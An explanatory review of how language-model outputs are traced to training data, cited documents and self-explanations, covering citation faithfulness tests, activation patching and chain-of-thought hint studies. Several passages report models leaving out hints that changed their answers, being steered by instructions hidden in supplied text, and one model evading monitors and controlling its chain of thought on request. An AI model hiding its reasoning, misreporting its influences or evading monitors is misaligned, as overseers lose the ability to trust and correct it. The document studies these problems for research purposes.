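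Dagli and colleagues tested whether tracing methods detect a text's influence on a model or only shared wording. They inserted copies of benchmark maths problems into the training data of small models, which then solved 82–90% of the leaked problems. AirRep, which compares learned representations of texts, found 90% of the copies for problems the model had memorised and 94% for problems it had not. Its success therefore depended on matching text and did not show whether a copy had affected the model. LoGRA, which uses the model's gradients, found 62% of the copies, and LoGRA and STRIDE together found 74%.

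For some purposes, a word match is enough. It can show that a model has reproduced a copyrighted paragraph or that a test question was in the training data, and anyone can check the match by reading the document.

### Who can run these methods

All of these methods need the training corpus, or at least a large sample of it. Some also need records that developers may not keep.

| Method | Weights | Records of the training run | Extra training |
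|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | No | The full recipe | One run per example |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | Yes | None | None |
| TracIn, SOURCE | Yes | Checkpoints | None |
| AdamW version of SGD-influence | Yes | Checkpoints, order of examples, state of the optimiser | None |
| Datamodels | No | The full recipe | Many runs on subsets |
| TRAK | Yes | None | Usually a few more models |
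| Word matching | No | None | None |

Meta has published the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but not its training corpus. People outside the company can patch the model's activations while it writes "Kampala [1]", but they can't trace the answer to the pages the model learned it from. To do that, researchers have to use a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo, or train one themselves.

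Computing power is the other obstacle. The gradient for a single training text has one entry per model weight, so for an 8-billion-weight model it takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. Liu and colleagues store the two factors a and g instead of their product when the factors take less space. Their software runs several attribution methods on a model with 110 billion weights using four Nvidia H200 chips, but the test covered only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens, while pretraining corpora contain trillions. Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences instead of their whole corpus, and their project still took 1,730 hours of computing on single chips.

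These limits matter most when money or blame depends on the result, for example when authors claim payment for the use of their work. Usually only the developer has the corpus and the computing power, and can also choose the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even if other methods have already given a different answer.

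## Tracing an output to cited documents

Anyone can read the document cited in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer "Kampala [1]", but people outside Meta can't look up which training pages the model learned about Uganda from. The document is a single sentence that agrees with the answer, so the citation is correct. However, the model may have produced "Kampala" from what it learned in training, then added the citation because the document matched.

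### Where the mark comes from

Most systems that cite documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds texts related to the user's question and inserts them into the prompt before the language model writes its answer. The Kampala example involved no search because van Dort and Heuss supplied the document themselves.

Wallat and colleagues sort citation systems by the order in which they retrieve texts, answer, and cite. Some let the model answer from memory and then search for texts that support the answer. Others give the model documents before it answers, but find the citations with a second, independent search. Both designs add citations after the answer, so any match with a text the model used is a coincidence. In a third design, used in the Kampala example, the model writes the citations itself as it answers. These citations may reflect what the model did, but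 they are not guaranteed to.

Some products also correct a model's citations after it has written them. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran describe algorithms for this in *CiteFix*. They had found that models in their own RAG product often struggled to name the right source, and they mention industry studies that put the citation accuracy of popular AI search engines at only about 74%. A corrected citation is more likely to support its claim, but it is no better evidence of where the model got the answer.

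### A unit, a domain and an evaluator

Research on citations and research on training data attribution developed in separate fields. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes both with the same three choices.

The attributable unit is the piece of output that needs a source. Formally, it is z = (x, y, i, j), where x is the prompt, y is the output, and i and j mark where the piece begins and ends. The unit includes the prompt because an answer such as "Kampala" is not a claim without the question it answers.

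A poor choice of units can make useless citations look good. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The response has no citation for the answer, three months, but has five in total for the word "novel" and the title, which the user had typed. An evaluation that averages over all citations could still score this response highly.

The attribution domain D is the set of texts that can count as sources, such as the training data or the documents in the prompt. The evaluator v gives each pair of unit and source a number, and the pairs that reach a cutoff α form the attribution set:

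A = {(z, s) : z ∈ Z, s ∈ D, v(z, s) ≥ α}

The simplest evaluator is exact match, which gives 1 if the source contains the unit's words and 0 if it doesn't. OLMoTrace searches for such matches. For the unit "Kampala", a sentence about Kampala's bus station would score 1.

For corroborative attribution, Worledge and colleagues use textual entailment, meaning that the source implies the claim. A person can check this by completing the sentence "According to Document 1, ...", though in practice researchers usually use a separate classifier. Entailment depends only on the two texts, so the answer is the same whichever model or person wrote the claim. For contributive attribution, Worledge and colleagues use a counterfactual evaluator, which depends on what the model would have written without the source, and its symbol includes an extra M for the model.

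The choice of evaluator is independent of the choice of domain. A researcher can look for causes among the documents in the prompt, or for support in the training data. Applying both evaluators to a cited document gives four cases:

| | The source influenced the answer | The source had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports the claim | The model read "Kampala" in the document | The model remembered "Kampala" and cited a document that agrees |
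| The source doesn't support the claim | The model misread the document, or obeyed an instruction hidden in it | The model remembered "Kampala" and cited a document that merely mentions the city |

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it (top left). The two cases on the right are post-rationalised citations, where the document had no causal effect on the statement. An entailment check detects the bottom right case, where the document doesn't support the statement, but not the top right case, where it does.

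### Removing a document

The obvious causal test is to delete a source from the prompt and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of source sᵢ as

score of sᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

where Q is the question, C is the set of supplied texts and R is the response. The response stays fixed. The researcher doesn't ask for a new answer after the deletion, but computes how probable the old one would have been.

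In an invented example, one document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and another states that Grace Auma chairs a local chess club. The user asks about each.

| Answer | Probability with both documents | Probability without the relevant one | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kampala" | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| "Grace Auma" | 0.90 | 0.003 | 5.7 |

The model needed the document to name Grace Auma, and hardly needed it to name Kampala.

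The result depends on what counts as the response. Suppose the model follows "Kampala" with "[1]" with a probability of 0.95 when the document is there, and 0.001 when there is nothing to cite. The score for the whole response, "Kampala [1]", is then 6.9, and nearly all of it comes from the mark. A careless test would conclude that the answer depended heavily on the document. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, allow for a narrower measurement, the probability of one selected stretch of the response given everything before it:

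p(rᵢ … rⱼ | C, Q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Someone who wants to know where the fact came from should select "Kampala" and leave out the mark.

The test runs the model once on the full prompt and once more with each source deleted, which is slow if the sources are the sentences of a long report. AttriBoT speeds this up by reusing the computation for the part of the prompt before the deletion, which saves about half the work. It can also test whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in high-scoring paragraphs, or use a smaller model from the same family to calculate the scores or shortlist sources. Combinations of these shortcuts made the test over 300 times faster for models with 70 billion weights or slightly more.

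Two of the shortcuts are risky when a fact has more than one source. If two paragraphs both state the answer, removing either one changes little, so the first round can discard both. This can happen even though paragraph scores closely matched the sum of their sentence scores in tests on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents. Using a smaller model from the same family can also make a document look more important than it was, because a model with 70 billion weights may have stored a fact that the smaller one has to get from the document.

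### ContextCite and its successors

ContextCite handles repetition in the prompt better because it removes many sentences at once. It deletes a random half of the sentences, on average, measures the probability p of the original response, and repeats this for other random selections. It then fits a linear model to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was in the prompt and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. COAR, which has two of the same authors, applies the same idea to a model's internal units instead of sentences.

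In one example about Antarctic weather, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite used only 32 random deletions. An ordinary linear fit couldn't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. ContextCite uses LASSO, which penalises the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. That works if only a few sentences matter, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found for most statements in their summaries and answers. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect, and removing both lowered the score by about the sum of their separate effects.

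The left side of the formula is the log-odds, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better than a probability does. Log-odds also make small changes near certainty more visible. In the invented example, deleting the document about Uganda cuts the odds of "Kampala" from 99:1 to 24:1, a change of 1.4 in log-odds but only 0.03 in log-probability. Both numbers are correct, so a report that the document "had no effect" should name the scale.

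Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on two sets of questions and one set of news summaries. Even with 32 deletions per response, it did better than scores based on gradients or similarity of meaning. Adding up the model's attention to each sentence came close to ContextCite for Llama but did badly for Phi, so attention by itself isn't a reliable guide to influence.

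The method is most useful when the text that caused an answer differs from the text that supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the supplied text that controlled the answer, and in more than 95% of cases ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source. A search for supporting text could easily miss it. They also showed Llama only the highest-scoring sentences and had it judge whether its own answer followed from them. Llama detected its mistakes more accurately this way than when it was given the whole context.

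Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, later reduced the computation the test needs. Their method uses deletions to learn how informative each attention head is, then scores sources from the attention weights alone. They report that it performs about as well as methods that use many deletions. *SelfCite* (2025) describes a simple rule that turns ContextCite's scores into citations by selecting some of the sentences. Citations made this way are contributive, unlike marks the model writes itself.

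### When memory would have been enough

If a model answers from memory, ContextCite should give every part of the context a low score. But low scores don't prove that the model answered from memory, because it could have read the answer in the document and would have remembered it otherwise.

| | Document present | Document absent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory available | "Kampala" | "Kampala" |
| Memory unavailable | ? | ? |

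Deleting text from the prompt fills in only the top row, because it cannot remove what the model learned in training. The test therefore measures whether the model needed the document, while a fact-checker usually wants to know whether the model used it. Two documents that repeat each other are less of a problem, because random deletions sometimes remove both.

Another test is to change the document instead of deleting it, for example so that it names Nairobi as Uganda's capital. If the model then answers "Nairobi", it evidently can follow a document that contradicts its memory, which makes it more plausible that it also used the true document. If it still answers "Kampala", it relied on memory despite the altered document. But the false document creates a conflict that the original prompt didn't have, so the model may handle the two prompts differently.

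Wallat and colleagues include a version of this test among their conditions for faithfulness. If the relevant information in a cited document changes, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, such as from memory. Because the model may have used memory, this condition can't be checked from the output alone, and they left testing it for future work. They instead tested whether adding irrelevant documents changed the citations when the answer stayed the same, which it shouldn't.

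### Carl Weathers in the State of the Union

They ran the test on Command-R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered 1,444 real questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. They then copied a phrase from the answer, typically about four tokens long, to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again.

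One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. Wallat and colleagues then added a passage on Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with "Carl Weathers" inserted in the middle of a sentence. The model cited that passage too.

| Passage that received the phrase | New answers that repeated the phrase | Of these, cited the altered passage |
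|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Passage judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Passage cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The widely repeated figure that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful comes from the middle row. It is the share of planted phrases that received a citation under the most favourable condition, not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers. It excludes the 226 cases in which the new answer no longer contained the phrase, and including them lowers the share to 39%.

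An altered passage might also have contained enough information to answer the question. To check, the researchers gave the model only that passage, and the model produced the original statement in 14–21% of cases. When given the passages it had first cited, it did so in 30–43%. The researchers had expected almost none in the first test and many more in the second. One possible explanation they give for the first result is that the planted words worked as a hint, which the model completed from memory.

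### One citation in seven

Khan and Bhuyan later published a controlled version of the experiment. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. From each cited sentence they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to another passage. They also measured how often the model would have cited that passage anyway:

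attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

The second term is zero for a passage that was already in the prompt but that the model had not cited. Without the planted words, the prompt is identical to the original, and the model gave the same answer because it always picked the most probable token. For random passages, the term was 0.2%.

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of the passage counts, the planted phrase seems to succeed in 79–90% of cases. But the model cites these passages 100% of the time without the phrase, because the experimenters selected passages that it cites. If only citations for the sentence that supplied the phrase count, the rates attributable to the phrase are 11–20%.

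Khan and Bhuyan also object to Wallat and colleagues counting only answers in which the phrase reappeared. Even with nothing planted, the four words reappeared in 60–74% of answers because the model tends to repeat itself.

The main results are for retrieved passages that the model had not cited. The first column is for Qwen itself, and the others are for three search agents trained from it.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
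|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. That matches NQ and HAGRID, but the rate over all three sets was 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. The rate on web pages was far lower, so no single figure describes the model.

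Part of the gap between 57% and 14% is probably due to the citation format. Command-R+ could cite several passages for one phrase. For Carl Weathers, it kept the two correct passages and added the Nixon passage. Qwen had to drop the correct passage to cite the wrong one, which it did in one case. It had named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When "Heath Ledger plays the" appeared at the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, Qwen cited that summary instead.

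A flagged citation doesn't show that the answer came from memory. Qwen may well have read Ledger's name in the article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the planted words are in the cartoon passage, so a model told to use only the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction. They didn't read a sample of cases to find out how often this explanation applies. Both experiments are good evidence that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but neither measures how often models cite documents they didn't need, as may have happened with "Kampala [1]".

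### Rewarding answers but not citations

The three agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for its outputs and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched a reference answer, so an agent that answered correctly was not penalised for citing the wrong passage.

Search-R1 and ReSearch showed no clear difference from Qwen on any of the four sets. R-Search had a higher rate than Qwen on all four, but only the 3-percentage-point increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the comparison was run in either of two other ways. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that training for correct answers doesn't improve citation faithfulness.

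The results rule out a large improvement but not a modest one. The study could reliably detect a difference of about 7 percentage points, which is half of Qwen's rate on NQ. On RAGTruth, where Qwen's rate was 2.9%, an improvement of that size was impossible. The agents had learned to search repeatedly, but in the experiment they received five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for Qwen, so its citations come from a more select group of questions. The study had no agent trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

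Khan and Bhuyan suggest making the test part of the reward. During training, a program could plant a phrase from the model's answer in an uncited passage and penalise the model if its citation moves to that passage. This would discourage the mistake, but the model might learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage without getting better at citing what it used.

### Patching the decision to cite

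Van Dort and Heuss looked for the units that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write "[1]". They based their prompts on PopQA, a collection of questions about single facts. Each question came with either a document that answers it or a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. For the Ugandan question, a distractor could be "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya". They instructed the model to write "[1]" only when the document was relevant, and never to cite information that it hadn't taken from the document.

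Van Dort and Heuss took their measurement right after the answer, where the model either opens a bracket or ends the sentence. They subtracted the logit of the full stop from the logit of the bracket, and used the normalised patching score to compare runs with the relevant document and runs with the distractor. They restricted this part of the study to prompts with the same structure and a clear preference in each run. They patched attention heads, MLP layers and the full vector for each token, in both directions.

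No single unit controlled citations. Restoring clean activations to one attention head in the middle layers typically recovered 10–30% of the model's preference for citing, but corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60%. This pattern would be expected if several conditions must all hold before the model cites.

The most interesting effect came from patching the activation at "Uganda" in the question, which was enough to restore or remove the citation even though the question is identical in both runs. In the first layer, an MLP processes the country's name in the document, and the result passes to the same name in the question. The activation there apparently carries information about whether the document mentions the same country. Units in layers 10 to 20 pass this signal on, and later units make the bracket more likely than the full stop.

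Van Dort and Heuss conclude that Llama relies heavily on a shallow heuristic, matching the entity in the question with one in the document. Their experiment is better evidence that the match matters than that the heuristic is shallow. A distractor about Kenya both names the wrong country and fails to answer the question, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of these two differences. A document about Uganda's coffee exports would separate them, because it names the right country without answering the question. If Llama cited that document for "Kampala", the match alone would be enough to produce a citation.

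Van Dort and Heuss also expected that, if the model cites a document because it used that document to answer, the activation at the answer would be among the most important for the citation. It wasn't, and they suggest that the model may select the citation in parallel with producing the answer. They may be right, but comparing the two runs is a poor test of this. A model that learned Uganda's capital in training writes "Kampala" in both runs, and its activations at that word may be similar whether the answer came from the document or from training. Swapping two similar activations changes little. They didn't map the units that produce the answer, so it's still unclear how much answering and citing overlap.

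### Turning citations up and down

They then scaled the outputs of the units they had found. To restore missing citations, they multiplied the output of every unit scoring above 0.10 by 1.2. This recovered more than 90% of the missing citations and hardly affected the answers. To remove citations of irrelevant documents, they multiplied the outputs of a stricter selection of units by 0.6. This suppressed 9 of 13 such citations but slightly reduced factual accuracy.

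Nine of 13 is 69%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 91%. The results for all of PopQA are more informative. Strengthening the units produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, and weakening them reduced both. So the units seem to control how readily the model cites, but adjusting them doesn't make it much better at recognising when it should. Strengthening them by only 10% gave the best balance.

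Van Dort and Heuss also tested the same units on 6,808 HotpotQA questions, where a correct citation had to name all the necessary documents and no others. Strengthening the units by 20% raised the share of correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4%. Both rates are low partly because the strict scoring gave no credit for phrases such as "from Document 1". The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%, which suggests that the units affect more than citations.

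These results come from one model with 8 billion weights, and the search for units used only short prompts with a single document. Patching located units but not the connections between them; finding those would require path patching. The measurement compares a bracket with a full stop, so it can't distinguish a unit that promotes citations from one that keeps the sentence from ending. A much larger model, or one trained specifically for RAG, may cite differently.

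### Access, and the use of a correct citation

The tests differ widely in the access they need:

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing the claim with the document | The answer and the document |
| Planting a phrase | Control over the documents in the prompt |
| Deleting sources, including ContextCite | The same control, and the probability of a given response |
| Scoring sources by learned attention | The attention weights from the run, and deletions to learn from |
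| Patching or scaling units | The ability to read and overwrite activations |

Users of an AI search engine normally can't choose which pages it puts in the prompt, so they can only do the first test. A customer who controls the prompt but doesn't receive probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. This would quickly show that the model needs the document to name Grace Auma, but detecting a drop from 99% to 96% for "Kampala" would take several hundred answers with the document and as many without it. The planting test costs less, and Khan and Bhuyan ran their whole study on free computing time from Kaggle, a website for data scientists.

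A correct citation is useful even if it explains nothing about the model. A reader who trusts the cited document can accept the claim, wherever the model got it. Worledge and colleagues mention legal documents that must comply with local law. The relevant statute is the right source for checking such a text, even if the model never saw the statute in training.

Whether a model answers from a document or from memory matters when the document changes. Suppose Uganda moved its capital and somebody updated Document 1. A model that reads the document would give the new answer, but one that answers from memory could still write "Kampala" and, if a match on "Uganda" is enough to produce a citation, add "[1]". Checking its earlier citations would not have revealed this problem, because they were all correct.

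Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should either leave out the citation or name its memory as the source. The Kampala prompt already included an instruction to leave out the citation in that case. To follow it, Llama would need some way to tell whether it had read "Kampala" or remembered it.

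## Asking the model to explain itself

The quickest way to check whether Llama got "Kampala" from Document 1 or from its training is to ask it. It will probably give a clear, sensible answer such as "I took it from Document 1." How reliable that answer is depends on how the model produces it.

### Another continuation of the text

Suppose the model answers "Kampala [1]" and the user asks, "Why did you say that?" The software adds the question to the conversation, and the model continues the text one token at a time, as it did before. It has no separate procedure for explanations. If it replies "I took it from Document 1", it writes "took" because that scored well after "I", and "Document" because that scored well after "I took it from".

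The scores depend partly on the text so far, which includes the document, both questions and the answer, and partly on stored activations. The model's attention heads computed vectors for each earlier token, and the software normally keeps them to avoid repeating the work. The heads use these vectors again as the model writes its explanation. If the software has deleted them, running the same text through the same weights recreates them, apart from rounding errors, because later tokens can't change the activations of earlier ones.

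When the model explains "Kampala", it therefore still has partial access to traces of how it produced that answer. A head in layer 10 can read only what the earlier positions held when they entered layer 10, and no head can read what the last MLP layer did just before the model chose "Kampala". The heads also have no access to a list of the training texts. The model may not use even the traces it can read. It could write "I took it from Document 1" from the text alone, because that sentence is likely in any conversation with a matching document and a citation.

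### Before the answer, after it, or about another answer

A self-explanation can take three forms, which need different tests.

| Kind | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, written before the answer | "Document 1 names the capital, so I will use it." | Change the chain and see whether the answer changes |
| Explanation given afterwards | "I took it from Document 1." | Find out by other means what influenced the answer |
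| Counterfactual | "I would have answered 'Nairobi' if the document had said so." | Make the change and ask again |

Explanations written before the answer have become common because of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. These explanations can influence the answer, whereas one written afterwards can't.

A chain of thought can influence a model's answer, but it doesn't always. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains short and inserted mistakes into them, and the effect on Claude models' answers varied a great deal by task. An answer may also depend both on the chain and on something the chain leaves out. For example, a model could be swayed by a user's opinion, write an argument for it, and then follow that argument.

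### The case against

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, discusses nearly the same example, "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer." He argues that the explanation is just the product of another run of the model. A real explanation would refer to the training data, weights or activations behind the output, and a model can't report these if it can't access them. Sarkar calls these generated explanations "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are meant to explain.

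The argument is convincing for training data. Llama can't look up which pages mentioned Kampala, so anything it says about them is a guess. But the argument doesn't rule out true reports about activations, because a model could base them on the stored vectors. Experiments are needed to find out whether models give true reports.

Sarkar also describes the New York lawyers who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the case was real and listed in legal databases. Sarkar wants chatbots to begin such replies with a disclaimer. He does, however, count the web references in Microsoft Copilot as true explanations, because they come from a mechanism separate from the model, unlike a mark such as "[1]" that the model writes itself.

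A different objection is that developers train models to please people. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". Training favours coherent and helpful responses, and models tend to agree with their users. People who rate explanations can't see how the model reached its answer, so they can reward only what sounds right. In studies that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite, people often found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. They also warn that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so that the model explains a decision it would not otherwise have made. They further claim that models lack access to their own processes, but they rely on Sarkar's argument for this, so the claim adds no independent support.

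They also distrust the usual tests of faithfulness. A model may answer differently when run twice on the same prompt, or when a comma is removed. It may still classify the sentiment of a text after every word that expresses sentiment is removed. Repeated runs can deal with some of these problems, but any test that relies on changing a prompt and comparing the answers has to allow for them.

### Planting a hint

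The best-known test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the model a reason for its answer that the experimenter already knows about.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as "A professor thinks it is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model's explanation or chain of thought admits that the hint played a part.

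acknowledgement rate = (switches that the text admits) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models, using six types of hint. Young reports that in their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more, their chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

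Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six hint types, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By hint type, they were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to the opinion of a user or authority (53.9%).

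The rise from 25% to 89.9% does not establish a trend, because the models differ and so do the judges that decide what counts as an admission. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three ways of judging gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the opinion hints, two of them agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

The rate can also be too low or too high. Suppose a hint changes 80 answers, and another 20 change to the hinted option for unrelated reasons. If the chains mention the hint in 60 of the 80 cases, the true rate is 75%, but the measured rate is 60%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. A random change to an open-ended answer rarely matches the hint. The rate can be too high because a model that mentioned every hint would score 100%, whether or not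 the hints affected its answers.

Users often see only the final answer, which tends to reveal less than the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer and checked both the chain of thought and the final answer for references to the hint.

| | Final answer refers to the hint | Final answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought refers to the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
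| Chain of thought doesn't | 0.5% | 11.8% |

These figures come from a keyword search, so a chain that mentions the professor's opinion would count as a reference even if it contains no admission of following it. Young found a similar gap and suggests that models suppress the admission in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and mostly state a conclusion. Either way, a reader who saw only the answer would have missed the hint in more than half of the cases.

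### What the model has to write down

The faithfulness of a chain of thought also depends on how a hint enters the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) covers 15 open models whose answers matched a preference in the prompt. In all 15, the chain was less likely to state the decision to follow the preference when the preference came from a tool rather than the user, and also less likely when the preference was implicit. Search results usually reach a model through a tool, so its chain may be particularly incomplete about the documents it used.

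Chains of thought are more informative when the model has to work something out to use a hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares two kinds of hint in eleven models and confirms a 2025 result by Emmons and colleagues. The simple hint is a letter hidden in a block of metadata. The complex hint is a calculation that yields the letter. For example, it could be the remainder when 7 × 13 + 4 is divided by 4, which is 3 and stands for D if A is 0. A model can copy a letter without writing anything about it, but if the calculation is too long for one pass through its layers, it has to write out the intermediate steps.

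A chain of thought is better evidence of the steps a model had to write down than of everything that influenced it. A model needs no written steps to name the capital of Uganda, so it can write anything about the source of that fact in its chain of thought and still answer "Kampala".

Models can do a growing set of tasks without writing out steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, reports a substantial fall in monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the chain of thought what a model is doing. In the tests, Astra performs a task, and another model reads only the chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most chain lengths.

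Most of the gap arose because Astra writes shorter chains, some nearly empty, which often omit the evidence. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests. It remained on a set of health questions where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers but the chain gave a reason that appeared independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers on that test cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so final answers can become more revealing even when the chains become less revealing.

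Astra can also control its chain on request. OpenAI gave it instructions such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official people called the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. It was only following instructions, but the chain didn't show how it found the name.

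OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. This fits the results for complex hints. But tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can complete without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. Astra also sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other evaluations. These are fair points about evasion, but the shorter and emptier chains appeared in tests where nobody had asked the model to hide anything.

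OpenAI is still looking for the cause of Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but is fairly confident that the architecture isn't responsible. Some safety researchers had been alarmed by press reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which send activations through the same layers several times. According to Fortune (2026), they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

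### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests work only when models follow the hints. Fewer models do so as they improve, which eventually leaves the tests with no cases to examine. Each test also measures only one influence, which the experimenter chose in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to unfaithful chains of thought that arise without a planted hint. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues found that a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with a chain of thought justifying each answer.

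Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure what explanations reveal. Their principle is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Take a model that has to say whether a patient has heart disease:

1. The model gives a diagnosis and an explanation.
2. The researchers pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features, such as age.
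3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first diagnosis and guesses what the model will say about the new patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model diagnoses the new patient, and the researchers check both guesses.

Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) compares the predictor's accuracy in the two conditions:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

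If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, then

NSG = (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30

The predictor got 20 of 100 guesses wrong without the explanations and 14 wrong with them, so the explanations removed 30% of its errors, a score of 0.30. If it had started with 50 wrong guesses, the same reduction of six would score only 0.12. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made prediction worse.

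Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. On average across five predictors, every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy, with gains ranging from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%. The conclusion was the same when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations shown to users.

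A model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly, however good its explanations are. To allow for this, the researchers ran two models many times on each question and computed the best NSG that any predictor could reach. For Qwen3-32B, the limit was 77.8% and the actual score was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit was 91.0% and the actual score was 34.9%. Most of the shortfall from 100% therefore comes from the explanations rather than from inconsistent answers.

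The averages also don't show how often explanations were misleading. For 5.8% to 15.1% of pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong guess. The smallest models had the highest rates, while the leading ones had rates between about 6% and 9%. In the income questions, explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues interpret this more as a sign that models struggle to describe how they use relevant information than as a sign that they hide social bias.

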